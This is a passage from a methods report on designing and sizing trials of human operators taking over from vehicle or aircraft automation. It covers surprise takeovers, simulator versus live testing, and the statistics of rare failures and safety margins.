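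The argument for a single unannounced transfer is that the worst failures may come from operators who don't think they are needed. Researchers can't identify those operators in a trial that keeps reminding them they are needed.

### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on this question. It reports three test-track experiments run for Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of reliable automation, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. In the two experiments analysed further, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

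*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the videos of those 76 drivers. The test car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h, with a hidden safety driver in the back seat. The stationary car was a balloon. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared about 3 seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The drivers had been told to expect this, and their instructions listed objects in the lane as a reason to intervene.

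About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never began to steer. Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30) as those who weren't (12 of 46). Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the object, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings.

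These results show the limits of several measures in earlier sections. In the larger of the two experiments, the typical driver visibly reacted about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but steered only about 1.5 seconds before. Measuring response time to the first look would have missed this delay. A SAGAT freeze might have shown that the drivers knew exactly where the object was, but they wrongly expected the car to avoid it, so a team using SAGAT should include a query about what the autonomy will do next. Twelve such events per driver would probably have hidden the problem, because few people would trust the car again after it had hit the object.

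The car in these experiments never issued a takeover request, whereas the invented aircraft sounds a tone. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes another test-track experiment in which the car requested a takeover shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took control and nobody crashed. The hazard and the type of automation also differed, so the request may not fully explain the better outcome. But the 28% crash rate applies most directly to failures that the autonomy doesn't detect, and a military trial should script some of those as well.

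### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Aviation researchers have tested surprise more directly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down. The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets. The researchers announced that one of the two test stalls would happen at a landmark. Before the other, they told the pilots that a new part of the experiment, about spatial disorientation, had begun. They then asked for a sickness rating from a scale beside the throttles, so that the pilots were looking away when the stall started.

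| | Announced | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first control response | 2.02 seconds | 4.12 seconds |
| Pushed the nose down first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle in time | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough to deal with the stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when surprised than when not surprised, and none met more. Every pilot recovered without coming near a critical safety limit, so a count of failed recoveries would have shown no difference.

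Some of the extra 2.1 seconds came from looking away rather than from surprise. An operator sorting camera images also looks away, so a handoff trial should include that delay. If the full 2.1 seconds were added to the invented takeover, the first effective input would come at 6.9 seconds instead of 4.8, and the operator would have to turn about 1.7 times as hard. Recovering from a stall is a different task, so this only illustrates how much an announcement could help.

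Half the pilots had the announced stall first and half had the surprise stall first, and the two groups did not differ significantly. With a good cover story, an event may therefore surprise even someone who has just been through it, though a study with ten pilots per group could easily miss a moderate effect of order.

In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues surprised 45 airline pilots with a stall in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots thought they were flying a familiarisation approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport. At about 1,950 feet above the ground, a tailwind built up to 74 knots within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. The researchers had briefed everyone on the recovery procedure, but only 10 pilots followed it fully and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot lost 1,700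 feet while saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and said afterwards that he had known what to do but couldn't make himself do it.

The same pilots later did well, on average, when an instructor checked them on announced stalls. But they had trained by then, and many had struggled in their first announced stall, so surprise explains only part of the improvement. Landman and colleagues designed their experiment partly because this one had no announced stall for comparison. A study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also describes the danger that a startled or surprised pilot will abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

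Advance warning doesn't improve every measure. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, operators who were told which situations might arise did no better on SAGAT or on self-ratings. Knowing what might happen is less useful than knowing when it will happen, and the pilots in the announced condition knew both.

### What the first 24 takeovers could hide

Suppose the six failures in the invented trial fall mostly on first takeovers:

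| | First takeovers | Later takeovers | All takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 24 | 264 | 288 |
| Mean effective-input latency | 6.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Failures | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Failure rate | 16.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The overall figures look almost the same as the figures for later takeovers, because first takeovers make up only a twelfth of the total. For the fleet described earlier, a failure rate of 2.1% means about 21 intrusions a year, and a rate of 16.7% means about 167. Operators who take over every 50 hours are neither complete beginners nor primed by a takeover 15 minutes ago, so the real number probably lies in between. Four failures in 24 is also a very imprecise result, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 37%. (The 264 later takeovers are less informative than they look too, because takeovers by the same operator tend to resemble one another.)

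Every team should report first takeovers separately, since doing so takes no extra effort. A plot of latency against takeover number, from 1 to 12, would also show whether operators were still improving when the trial ended.

### Designing for surprise

The team can make each operator's first takeover a real surprise. Operators need to know how to take over, so they should practise in an earlier session, preferably days before. They should then start the trial believing that it is about sorting images. Everyone should practise the same way. In an experiment by Landman (2023), some pilots practised by bringing on stalls themselves, while others practised from paused situations. In a surprise stall, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. The team gets only one surprise takeover per operator, so it should run to the end without a freeze.

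A cover story works only once, and operators from the same squadron talk to each other. The team should run all the surprise takeovers within a few days, ask operators to keep quiet, and ask each one afterwards whether they had expected anything. Landman and colleagues asked that question, and every pilot said that in the surprise condition they had not expected an upset at the landmark.

A long quiet period before the first takeover lets operators come to rely on the automation. Thirty minutes per operator, as in the Volvo experiments, would add 12 hours to the trial's 72. Thirty minutes before every takeover would double the trial to 144 hours, and operators would still know that another request was coming.

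Randomizing the timing is a cheaper way to make takeovers less predictable. If takeovers come exactly every 15 minutes, operators can watch the clock. The team can instead draw the gaps between takeovers from an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, so that a takeover never becomes more likely the longer the operator waits. About one gap in eight would be shorter than two minutes, which is too short for the aircraft to settle, so the team should add a fixed minimum. Operators could then relax only during that minimum.

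The team can also vary the triggers, for example by alternating a navigation failure with icing, a lost sensor and conflicting traffic, with each trigger coming first for six operators. This stops operators from preparing a single response, but leaves only 72 takeovers per trigger. Visible warning signs also need to vary. In a study of 16 drivers by DeGuzman (2019), participants trained to recognise predictable automation failures took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it was not. If the invented aircraft always flew into cloud before a failure, operators would learn to treat cloud as the takeover request.

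A less obvious drawback of varied triggers is that operators may finish a trial better prepared for surprises than the crews they represent. Annemarie Landman told PsyPost (2018) that unpredictable, varied simulator sessions seem to teach pilots to deal with surprises.

Another way to deal with cues is to run catch trials, in which the aircraft flies the same lead-in, along the same boundary and in the same weather, but nothing fails. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a similar method in a driving simulator. Some pedestrians stepped into the road and others did not, and the two versions looked identical until the pedestrian reached the edge of the road. In the invented trial, an operator who grabs the stick during catch trials is responding to the lead-in, so their fast takeovers deserve less credit.

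Adding one catch trial for each takeover roughly doubles the flying time, and a failure still follows half of the lead-ins. False expectations can also change behaviour. Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, found that drivers in a simulator braked more slowly but kept their lane more precisely when a distraction they expected didn't come. The team should therefore use the same mix of catch trials for every display it compares.

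### Simulator or live vehicle?

Only a simulator can safely give an operator an unannounced failure with nobody ready to step in. Simulators can surprise people very well, and all 45 pilots in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment agreed that the stall had surprised them. Simulators seem less effective at frightening people. Landman and colleagues' pilots rated their anxiety at about 4 out of 10 in the surprise stall and about 3 in the announced one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Real danger could make surprised operators perform worse than either experiment suggests.

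Simulators also reproduce motion imperfectly. Schroeder and colleagues more than doubled the shaking that warns of a stall, and most of their test pilots still found it weaker than in the aircraft. One airline pilot produced swings of more than 1 g during a high-altitude recovery, which a simulator can't make a pilot feel. This limitation matters for a pilot in a modified F-16, but much less for the operator in the invented trial, whose real ground station doesn't move.

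People's performance can be worse in a simulator than in a live vehicle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues explain in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies found people drove worse and responded later after a period of automation. In Pipkorn's test-track experiment with takeover requests, drivers did about as well after automation as after manual driving. She thinks the timing of the request explains the difference better than the change from simulator to track does. Comparing a simulator with a live vehicle requires the same event, request and time budget in both.

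Live trials are artificial in their own ways. On the Volvo test track there was no other traffic, a test leader sat in the car, and everyone knew they were in a study. Operators may also take more risks, or wait longer, if they know a safety pilot will step in.

The safety pilot also cuts off the slow responses that a surprise trial is meant to find. Suppose the aircraft drifts at 10 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared. By the formula used earlier, it must start turning at least 2 seconds before it would reach the line, which is 8 seconds into the budget. A safety pilot who needs 1.5 seconds to react has to decide at 6.5 seconds, so an operator who would have turned successfully at 7 seconds never gets the chance.

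The team can avoid much of this by drawing the closed airspace on the operator's map well short of any real boundary. The safety pilot can then let the aircraft cross the line. Where that isn't possible, the team should fix the rules for scoring interventions before the first flight:

- If the aircraft had already passed the last point at which it could have turned in time, the takeover failed.
- If the safety pilot stepped in earlier because of how the takeover was going, the outcome is unknown. The response time is censored, and the team calculates the failure rate twice, once with every such run as a success and once with every one as a failure.
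- If the reason had nothing to do with the takeover, such as another aircraft nearby, the team excludes the run and reports the exclusion.

Suppose 24 operators each have one live surprise takeover. Twenty succeed, one enters the closed airspace, and the safety pilot steps in early in the other three. The failure rate is then between 1 in 24 and 4 in 24, before allowing for chance. Dropping the three interrupted runs would give 1 in 21, close to the low end of that range.

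### Exploring or testing a difference

Trials that deliberately surprise operators need approval. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022) requires a scientific review and an ethics review for research that falls under it, and the ministry's *MODREC Application Template* (2026) puts the scientific review first. The scientific review is a good time to decide whether the trial is exploratory or tests a difference, because the two kinds of trial support different claims.

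The 24 surprise takeovers are well suited to an exploratory trial, which is meant to find what can go wrong. If four operators watch the aircraft drift and never touch the stick, the team has found a serious problem, though it can't say how common the problem is. The team also can't use these takeovers to claim that operators handle surprise better with one display than another or, if no operator fails, that surprise is harmless.

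Before a trial tests for a difference, its designers need to choose a measure, the smallest difference worth detecting and the number of operators. Comparing displays on first takeovers takes many operators, because each operator can have only one. With 12 operators per display, the smallest difference a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 1.2 standard deviations. If first response times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, that is 2.4 seconds, nearly a quarter of the time budget. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-second difference would take about 128 operators, 64 per display.

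The team can detect much smaller differences between the displays in the 264 later takeovers, because every operator uses both. It can then claim that one display is faster for operators who expect a request. To claim the same for surprised operators, it would need evidence that surprise slows people equally on both displays, and 24 first takeovers are unlikely to provide it.

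## How many transfers are needed to count rare failures?

To find out how often takeovers fail, a team can run many of them and count the failures. This method assumes less about how failures arise than any other. The team only has to apply the failure criterion it fixed before the trial, without knowing whether a failure came from a slow response, misplaced trust in the map or a rejected takeover command. A model that predicts failures from response times may have the relationship wrong, and nobody might find out until the aircraft is in service.

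Counting still depends on two assumptions. The first is that scripted takeovers resemble those in service, which is doubtful when operators expect a request. The second is that the results of takeovers are independent, which is doubtful when each operator takes over 12 times. The calculations below first assume independence, then correct for repeated takeovers by the same operator.

### The price of a clean record

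If every takeover has the same probability p of failing, the chance of n takeovers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, ten takeovers in a row will succeed 60% of the time, so ten successes prove very little. Fifty-nine in a row will succeed only 4.8% of the time. A team that sees 59 clean takeovers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. For any confidence level C, the number of clean takeovers needed is

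$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table rounds up to whole takeovers and operators. It uses the trial's schedule of 12 takeovers per operator, 15 minutes apart, and the fleet of 50 aircraft with 1,000 takeovers a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean takeovers needed | Operators | Hours of testing | Failures a year in the fleet at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
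| 1% | 299 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 | 749 | 1 |

A programme could feasibly run the trial in the second row, but the one in the third row would need as many takeovers as the whole fleet makes in three years.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Handoff testers can accumulate trials faster because they can script a takeover every 15 minutes instead of waiting for one.

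Testers can't speed up human operators as they can a simulation. The Department of Defense guidebook says that faster-than-real-time simulation can examine an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios, but it lists tests with people among the small-sample methods. It recommends using those tests to check the results of the large simulations.

The required number of takeovers also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The 1% claim requires 69 clean takeovers at that level, 299 at 95% and 459 at 99%. A contractor's "demonstrated" failure rate is therefore incomplete without a confidence level.

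The 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were 1% or higher, a record this clean would occur no more than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. To calculate that probability, the team would need prior information about the rate.

### The rule of three, and what one failure does

If n takeovers all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The exact limit p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The rule follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If all 288 takeovers in the invented trial succeeded, the rule would give 1.04%, and the exact answer is 1.03%. The trial would need 11 more successful takeovers to support the 1% claim.

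Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications they haven't yet seen. Many know it from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to the medical literature of 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. With only ten clean takeovers, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

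Statistical software may give a different upper limit for the same record. A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% on each side, but GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a count of zero leaves nothing on the lower side. The upper limit then has 97.5% confidence. For 288 clean takeovers it is 1.27% instead of 1.03%, so a team should say which limit it is reporting.

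The rule of three no longer works once a takeover fails. The exact binomial limit does. It is the value of p at which a trial would produce k failures or fewer only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

| Failures | Observed rate in 288 takeovers | Upper limit for 288 takeovers | Takeovers needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 473 |
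| 2 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 628 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 4.1% | 1,182 |

Allowing one failure raises the number of takeovers needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473. A team that plans exactly 299 can't have any failures, and good designs often have at least one. A design that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of getting through 299 takeovers without a failure. If the team plans 473 takeovers and allows one failure, the same design has a 92% chance of passing.

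Measuring the failure rate requires even more takeovers than showing that it is below a limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% of its value requires about 96 failures, which would take about 9,600 takeovers at a failure rate of 1%.

### Telling two designs apart

Suppose that takeovers fail 2% of the time with the current display and 1% of the time with a new one. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of takeovers per display is

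$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.0295}{0.0001}\approx 2{,}300$$

That is 4,600 takeovers for both displays, or 16 times as many as in the invented trial. Fisher's exact test, one of the methods Telford describes for deciding how many missiles to test, would need about 2,500 per display. Detecting smaller differences takes far more takeovers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling a 1.5% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 7,700 per display.

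The comparison needs so many takeovers partly because chance affects both failure counts. If the team already knew that the current display fails exactly 2% of the time, it could test only the new one, with about 1,300 takeovers. Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as known, and still find that showing a 20% improvement with 80% power takes 11 billion miles. They add that the human rate is uncertain and changing, so a proper comparison would take even more miles.

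With 144 takeovers per display, the invented trial has almost no chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Even if one display had no failures, the other would need six for Fisher's test to show a significant difference at the 5% level. The trial would therefore probably find no significant difference in failures, whichever display was better.

*Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), criticizes government and industry for sizing tests with power calculations for a single overall mean. A handoff trial large enough to compare mean response times may be far too small to compare failures. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures* calls continuous measures "always preferable" because they almost always need smaller samples. That is sound advice for reducing sample size,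 but a continuous measure isn't necessarily a good substitute for the failures an official cares about.

### Why 12 takeovers by one operator count for less

An operator who misunderstands the authority switch may fail several takeovers, while a colleague who understands it fails none. Twelve takeovers by one operator therefore provide less information than one takeover by each of 12 operators.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results of takeovers by the same operator are. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. It is 0 if takeovers by the same operator are no more alike than takeovers by different operators, and 1 if each operator either always fails or always succeeds. With an overall failure rate of 1%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that an operator who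 has failed once has about an 11% chance of failing any other given takeover.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of takeovers per operator. With 12 takeovers each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The 288 takeovers are therefore equivalent to about 288 / 2.1 = 137 independent ones. If none of the 288 failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.2% instead of 1.0%.

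Ignoring this can leave a trial far too small. *A Cluster Randomized Study of The Safety of Integrated Treatment of Trachoma* describes a drug trial in Mali designed to distinguish a 5% rate of side effects from an 8% rate. The plan was for 1,500 people per treatment, in villages of about 750, with everyone in a village receiving the same treatment. The sample-size calculation treated people in the same village as independent, which left the trial "grossly underpowered", in the paper's words. Even if the correlation within villages were only 0.01, those 1,500 people would provide about as much information as 177 independent people.

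A handoff team can avoid much of the loss by recruiting more operators. These five trials each have 288 takeovers without a failure and a correlation of 0.1:

| Operators | Takeovers each | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 1 | 288 | 1.0% |
| 96 | 3 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 48 | 6 | 192 | 1.5% |
| 24 | 12 | 137 | 2.2% |
| 12 | 24 | 87 | 3.4% |

The same thing happens if the team doubles the size of the trial. Giving 24 operators 24 takeovers each lowers the upper limit from 2.2% to 1.7%, while giving 48 operators 12 each lowers it to 1.1%. By this formula, one operator never counts as more than 1/ρ independent takeovers, which is ten here, however long the session lasts. More operators also mean more first takeovers, which are the closest the trial comes to a real surprise. But each new operator needs recruiting and training, so a programme may reasonably settle for about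 48 operators with six takeovers each.

The design effect is only an approximation for very rare failures, and it probably makes the limit too high. If failure probabilities vary between operators according to a beta distribution, a common assumption, the limit for the original trial is about 1.6% instead of 2.2%. The correction matters much less when comparing two displays if every operator uses both.

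When no takeover fails, the team can't estimate the correlation within operators from its own results, because all 288 outcomes are the same. Response times do vary, but their correlation within operators may differ from that of failures. The team has to assume a value, ideally from earlier trials with similar operators, and show how much the upper limit on the failure rate depends on it. For 288 clean takeovers, a correlation of 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1.6%, and 0.2 gives 3.3%. If the correlation were 1, the trial would amount to 24 independent results, and the limit would be 12%.

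### Stopping early without cheating

Suppose a team plans 299 takeovers, has one failure, and continues to 473 because the table above lists 473 takeovers with one failure as enough. They would have been enough if the team had planned them from the start. If the team allows itself to extend the trial after a failure, the probability of passing a design with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to 7.6%. If it also allows a second extension, to 628 takeovers with two failures, the probability reaches 9.3%.

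Restarting the count after every failure is worse. If the failure rate is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 takeovers will include 299 clean ones in a row. Engineers may say that they fixed the problem after each failure. A real fix justifies a new count, but if the fix did nothing, the team has just kept testing until it got a lucky run.

The team can validly give a design a second chance if it sets the rules before the trial and requires more takeovers. For example, it could pass a design after 350 clean takeovers, or after 514 if exactly one of the first 350 failed and none of the next 164 did. A design with a 1% failure rate would then have a 5% chance of passing. A design with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 91% chance, compared with 74% under the 299-takeover plan.

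Sequential testing extends this idea by checking the results after every takeover. Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, trace its formal origin to a US Navy captain in the Second World War who wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending anti-aircraft gunnery tests early. In response, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. It keeps a running score of how much better a bad failure rate explains the results than a good one does:

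$$\Lambda=k\ln\frac{p_b}{p_g}+s\ln\frac{1-p_b}{1-p_g}$$

Here k is the number of failures, s is the number of successes, and p_b and p_g are the failure rates that count as bad and good. The team accepts the design when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) and rejects it when the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α). The risk of rejecting a good design is approximately α, and the risk of accepting a bad one is approximately β.

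With an acceptable failure rate of 0.1%, an unacceptable rate of 1%, α of 10% and β of 5%, each successful takeover lowers the score by 0.009 and each failure raises it by 2.3, so one failure cancels about 254 successes. A design passes if its first 320 takeovers all succeed. The test rejects a design if two of its first 262 takeovers fail.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, this sequential test takes about 390 takeovers on average, compared with 473 for the fixed plan that allows one failure. If the true rate is 1%, it takes about 210, compared with about 190 for a fixed plan that stops at its second failure. The savings are modest for failures this rare because even a design that never fails must complete 320 takeovers to pass. Sequential tests have a reputation for large savings, and Wojton and colleagues argue that US defence testers underuse them.

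A programme also cannot budget for the average test length. After one failure, the design needs 575 takeovers in total to pass, and after two it needs 831. For this reason, a US military handbook on reliability testing, which Wojton and colleagues quote, advises planning for the maximum length. The review also lists practical obstacles. Defence programmes fix the number of runs and the resources early, officials may disagree about whether a run failed, and scoring may take longer than the time between runs.

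The scoring problem is smaller for the invented trial, since software can apply both failure criteria immediately. But takeovers by the same operator are still correlated, and the stopping rule above ignores this. The team should check the score only after each operator has finished all 12 takeovers, and set its stopping limits by simulating operators who differ in how often they fail. An outside committee could decide when to stop, as in clinical trials, so that the decision isn't made by people who hope the design will pass.

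## Can safety margins stand in for failures?

A count of failures treats all successful takeovers alike. An operator who makes an effective input with 0.3 seconds to spare counts the same as one with 7 seconds, although the first nearly failed. A safety margin, the time or distance left before harm at the worst moment of a transfer, records this difference. Every takeover with a response has a margin, so a team can also learn from the 98 or 99 in every 100 that succeed.

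In the invented trial, the simplest margin is the time left in the 10-second budget at the first effective input. The takeover described at the start had a margin of 5.2 seconds. If the simulation keeps running after the aircraft crosses the line, an operator who responds after 11 seconds has a margin of −1 second. (A real trial should also subtract the time the aircraft needs to turn. The examples below leave it out to keep the arithmetic simple.)

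### What the team gains by measuring margins

Suppose that margins follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and that a takeover fails when its margin is below zero. A design that fails 1% of the time then has a mean margin of 4.65 seconds, and one that fails 2% of the time has a mean of 4.11. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift of 0.545 seconds, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs this many independent takeovers per design:

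$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.85\times 4}{0.545^2}\approx 212$$

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the shift. Counting failures would take about 2,300 takeovers per display, 11 times as many as comparing margins. With 144 takeovers per display, the invented trial has a 64% chance of detecting the difference if the team compares margins.

The loss from reducing a measurement to pass or fail has been familiar to statisticians for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting a normally distributed measure at its mean costs as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases. Splitting it one standard deviation from the mean costs 55%. The share of the explained variance that survives the split is

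$$e^2=\frac{h^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the proportion of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. With 1.5% of cases on the failing side, only about 10% survives, so the team needs about ten times as many takeovers. This agrees well with the elevenfold difference above.

Defence statisticians give similar advice but report smaller reductions in sample size. Lillard (2013), in *Censored Data Analysis*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, measures how long an aircraft takes to find its target instead of whether it does so within six hours, and treats searches that found nothing as censored. In one of his examples, showing that a system beats an 80% success requirement by 10 percentage points takes 26 runs instead of 39. In another, detecting a 40-point difference between conditions takes 24 runs instead of 44.

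The saving is much larger in the handoff example because failures are so rare. But that rarity also leaves the team with hardly any data from the part of the curve it relies on. Lillard warns testers to check the assumed distribution against their data, and to go back to pass-or-fail scoring if they can't find one that fits.

### When the typical margin misleads

Response times have a long tail of slow responses, so a normal curve probably underestimates the failure rate. Under a log-normal curve with the same means and standard deviation, the two designs would fail 2.8% and 3.9% of the time, instead of 1% and 2%. The better design would still fail less often, but no longer half as often.

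Two designs can also have the same mean margin but very different failure rates. A reader's comment on *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post about dichotomisation, describes two groups with equal means and unequal spread. A comparison of means would not show the difference in their tails. With a mean margin of 4.65 seconds, a design fails 1% of the time if the standard deviation is 2 seconds, but 3.1% of the time if it is 2.5 seconds. The team should therefore compare the spread as well as the mean.

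A worse problem arises when failures come from operators who never notice the request. Suppose a new display explains the fault better than the current one but has a softer tone:

| | Current display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin when the operator notices | 5.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Takeovers that fail because the operator responds too late | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Takeovers that fail because the operator never notices | 0.5% | 2.0% |
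| All failures | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The new display gives most operators more time but fails twice as often. If the team enters a margin of zero for each missed request, the new display still has the higher average margin, at 5.9 seconds against 5.2. With 212 independent takeovers per display, the team would have a better than 90% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the more dangerous display. Fitting a normal curve to these margins would also put the displays in the wrong order, with predicted failure rates of 0.5% for the current display and 0.3% for the new one.

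Changing the value entered for a missed request doesn't solve this. If the team let each run continue for a minute and entered −50 seconds, the two means would be almost equal, at 4.9 seconds each. The result would depend on how long the team happened to let the simulation run.

The team should count missed requests separately, although distinguishing a 0.5% miss rate from a 2% one this way takes about 860 takeovers per display. It can learn more from each run by recording the time to the first look. An operator who takes 7 seconds to look at the flight display has nearly missed the request, even if a quick turn afterwards leaves a reasonable margin. But an operator who has taken off a headset might miss a request completely without ever having been slow to look before.

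Cohen accepted that when data are extremely skewed or uneven, a split could reveal more than the original measure. He still preferred methods that keep all the information and model the unusual shape directly. For a handoff trial, that means separately modelling the chance of noticing and the margin after noticing.

### Fitting a curve to the smallest margins

Extreme-value models use the worst observed margins to estimate the chance of even worse ones, without assuming that all margins follow one familiar curve. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of traffic-safety research, explains that a count of near misses below some threshold doesn't show how likely a crash is. An extreme-value model estimates that likelihood by extending the tail of the measurements to the point of collision.

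The most common version, called peaks over threshold, works like this in a handoff trial:

1. Choose a threshold, such as a margin of 2 seconds, and keep only the takeovers below it.
2. Record how far below the threshold each of them fell.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of curves for tails, to those distances.
4. Multiply the share of takeovers below the threshold by the fitted chance that such a takeover falls all the way to zero.

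As a formula, the estimated failure rate is

$$P(M<0)=\zeta\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here M is the margin, u is the threshold, and ζ is the share of takeovers with margins below u. The scale β sets how quickly the tail falls, and the shape ξ sets how heavy it is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−u/β).

Suppose 29 of the 288 takeovers have margins below 2 seconds and the fitted scale is 0.9 seconds. The estimated failure rate is 1.1% if the shape is zero, 0.5% if it is −0.2, and 1.6% if it is 0.2. With only 29 observations, the standard error of the shape is about 0.19, so the fitted shape could easily be off by 0.2. The team also has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer takeovers to fit, while a higher one brings in ordinary takeovers that may be of little use for estimating the extremes.

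The method also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near-failures. That is plausible when operators respond too slowly, but not when they miss the request altogether. The smallest margins among operators who noticed the request can't show how many operators missed it.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

Traffic researchers have tested such predictions against crash records. In Songchitruksa and Tarko's *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, estimates for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights had a "promising relationship" with past crashes. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, a related study, also found a promising relationship, but its estimates had large variances because the observation period was too short. Its simulations suggested that a few weeks of near-miss data could give estimates about as precise as three years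 of crash counts.

More recent researchers disagree about how much data is enough. *How long is long enough for traffic conflict observation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about 50 hours of laser-sensor data from a junction in Harbin, China, and found that 15 to over 45 hours was enough, depending on the situation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Uncertainty in Crash Risk Prediction for Road Safety Analysis* (Aminghafouri, 2025) used up to a year of continuous data from four junctions without traffic lights in Kitchener, Canada. It found that reliable predictions needed hundreds of days of data, and concluded that the common practice of using short-term data is inadequate.

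Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "enough" data. Zheng and colleagues judged the data by how quickly the estimates converged. Aminghafouri found that the average prediction can settle early while the interval around it remains too wide to be useful. A handoff team should therefore check the width of the interval even when the average has settled.

Some studies have no crashes to check against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied an extreme-value model to data from Waymo's self-driving cars and tested it on severe near misses left out of the fitting. The model's average estimates were mostly higher than the observed numbers, and some observed numbers fell outside its intervals. Predicting severe near misses is a useful check, but a model could pass it and still be wrong about crashes.

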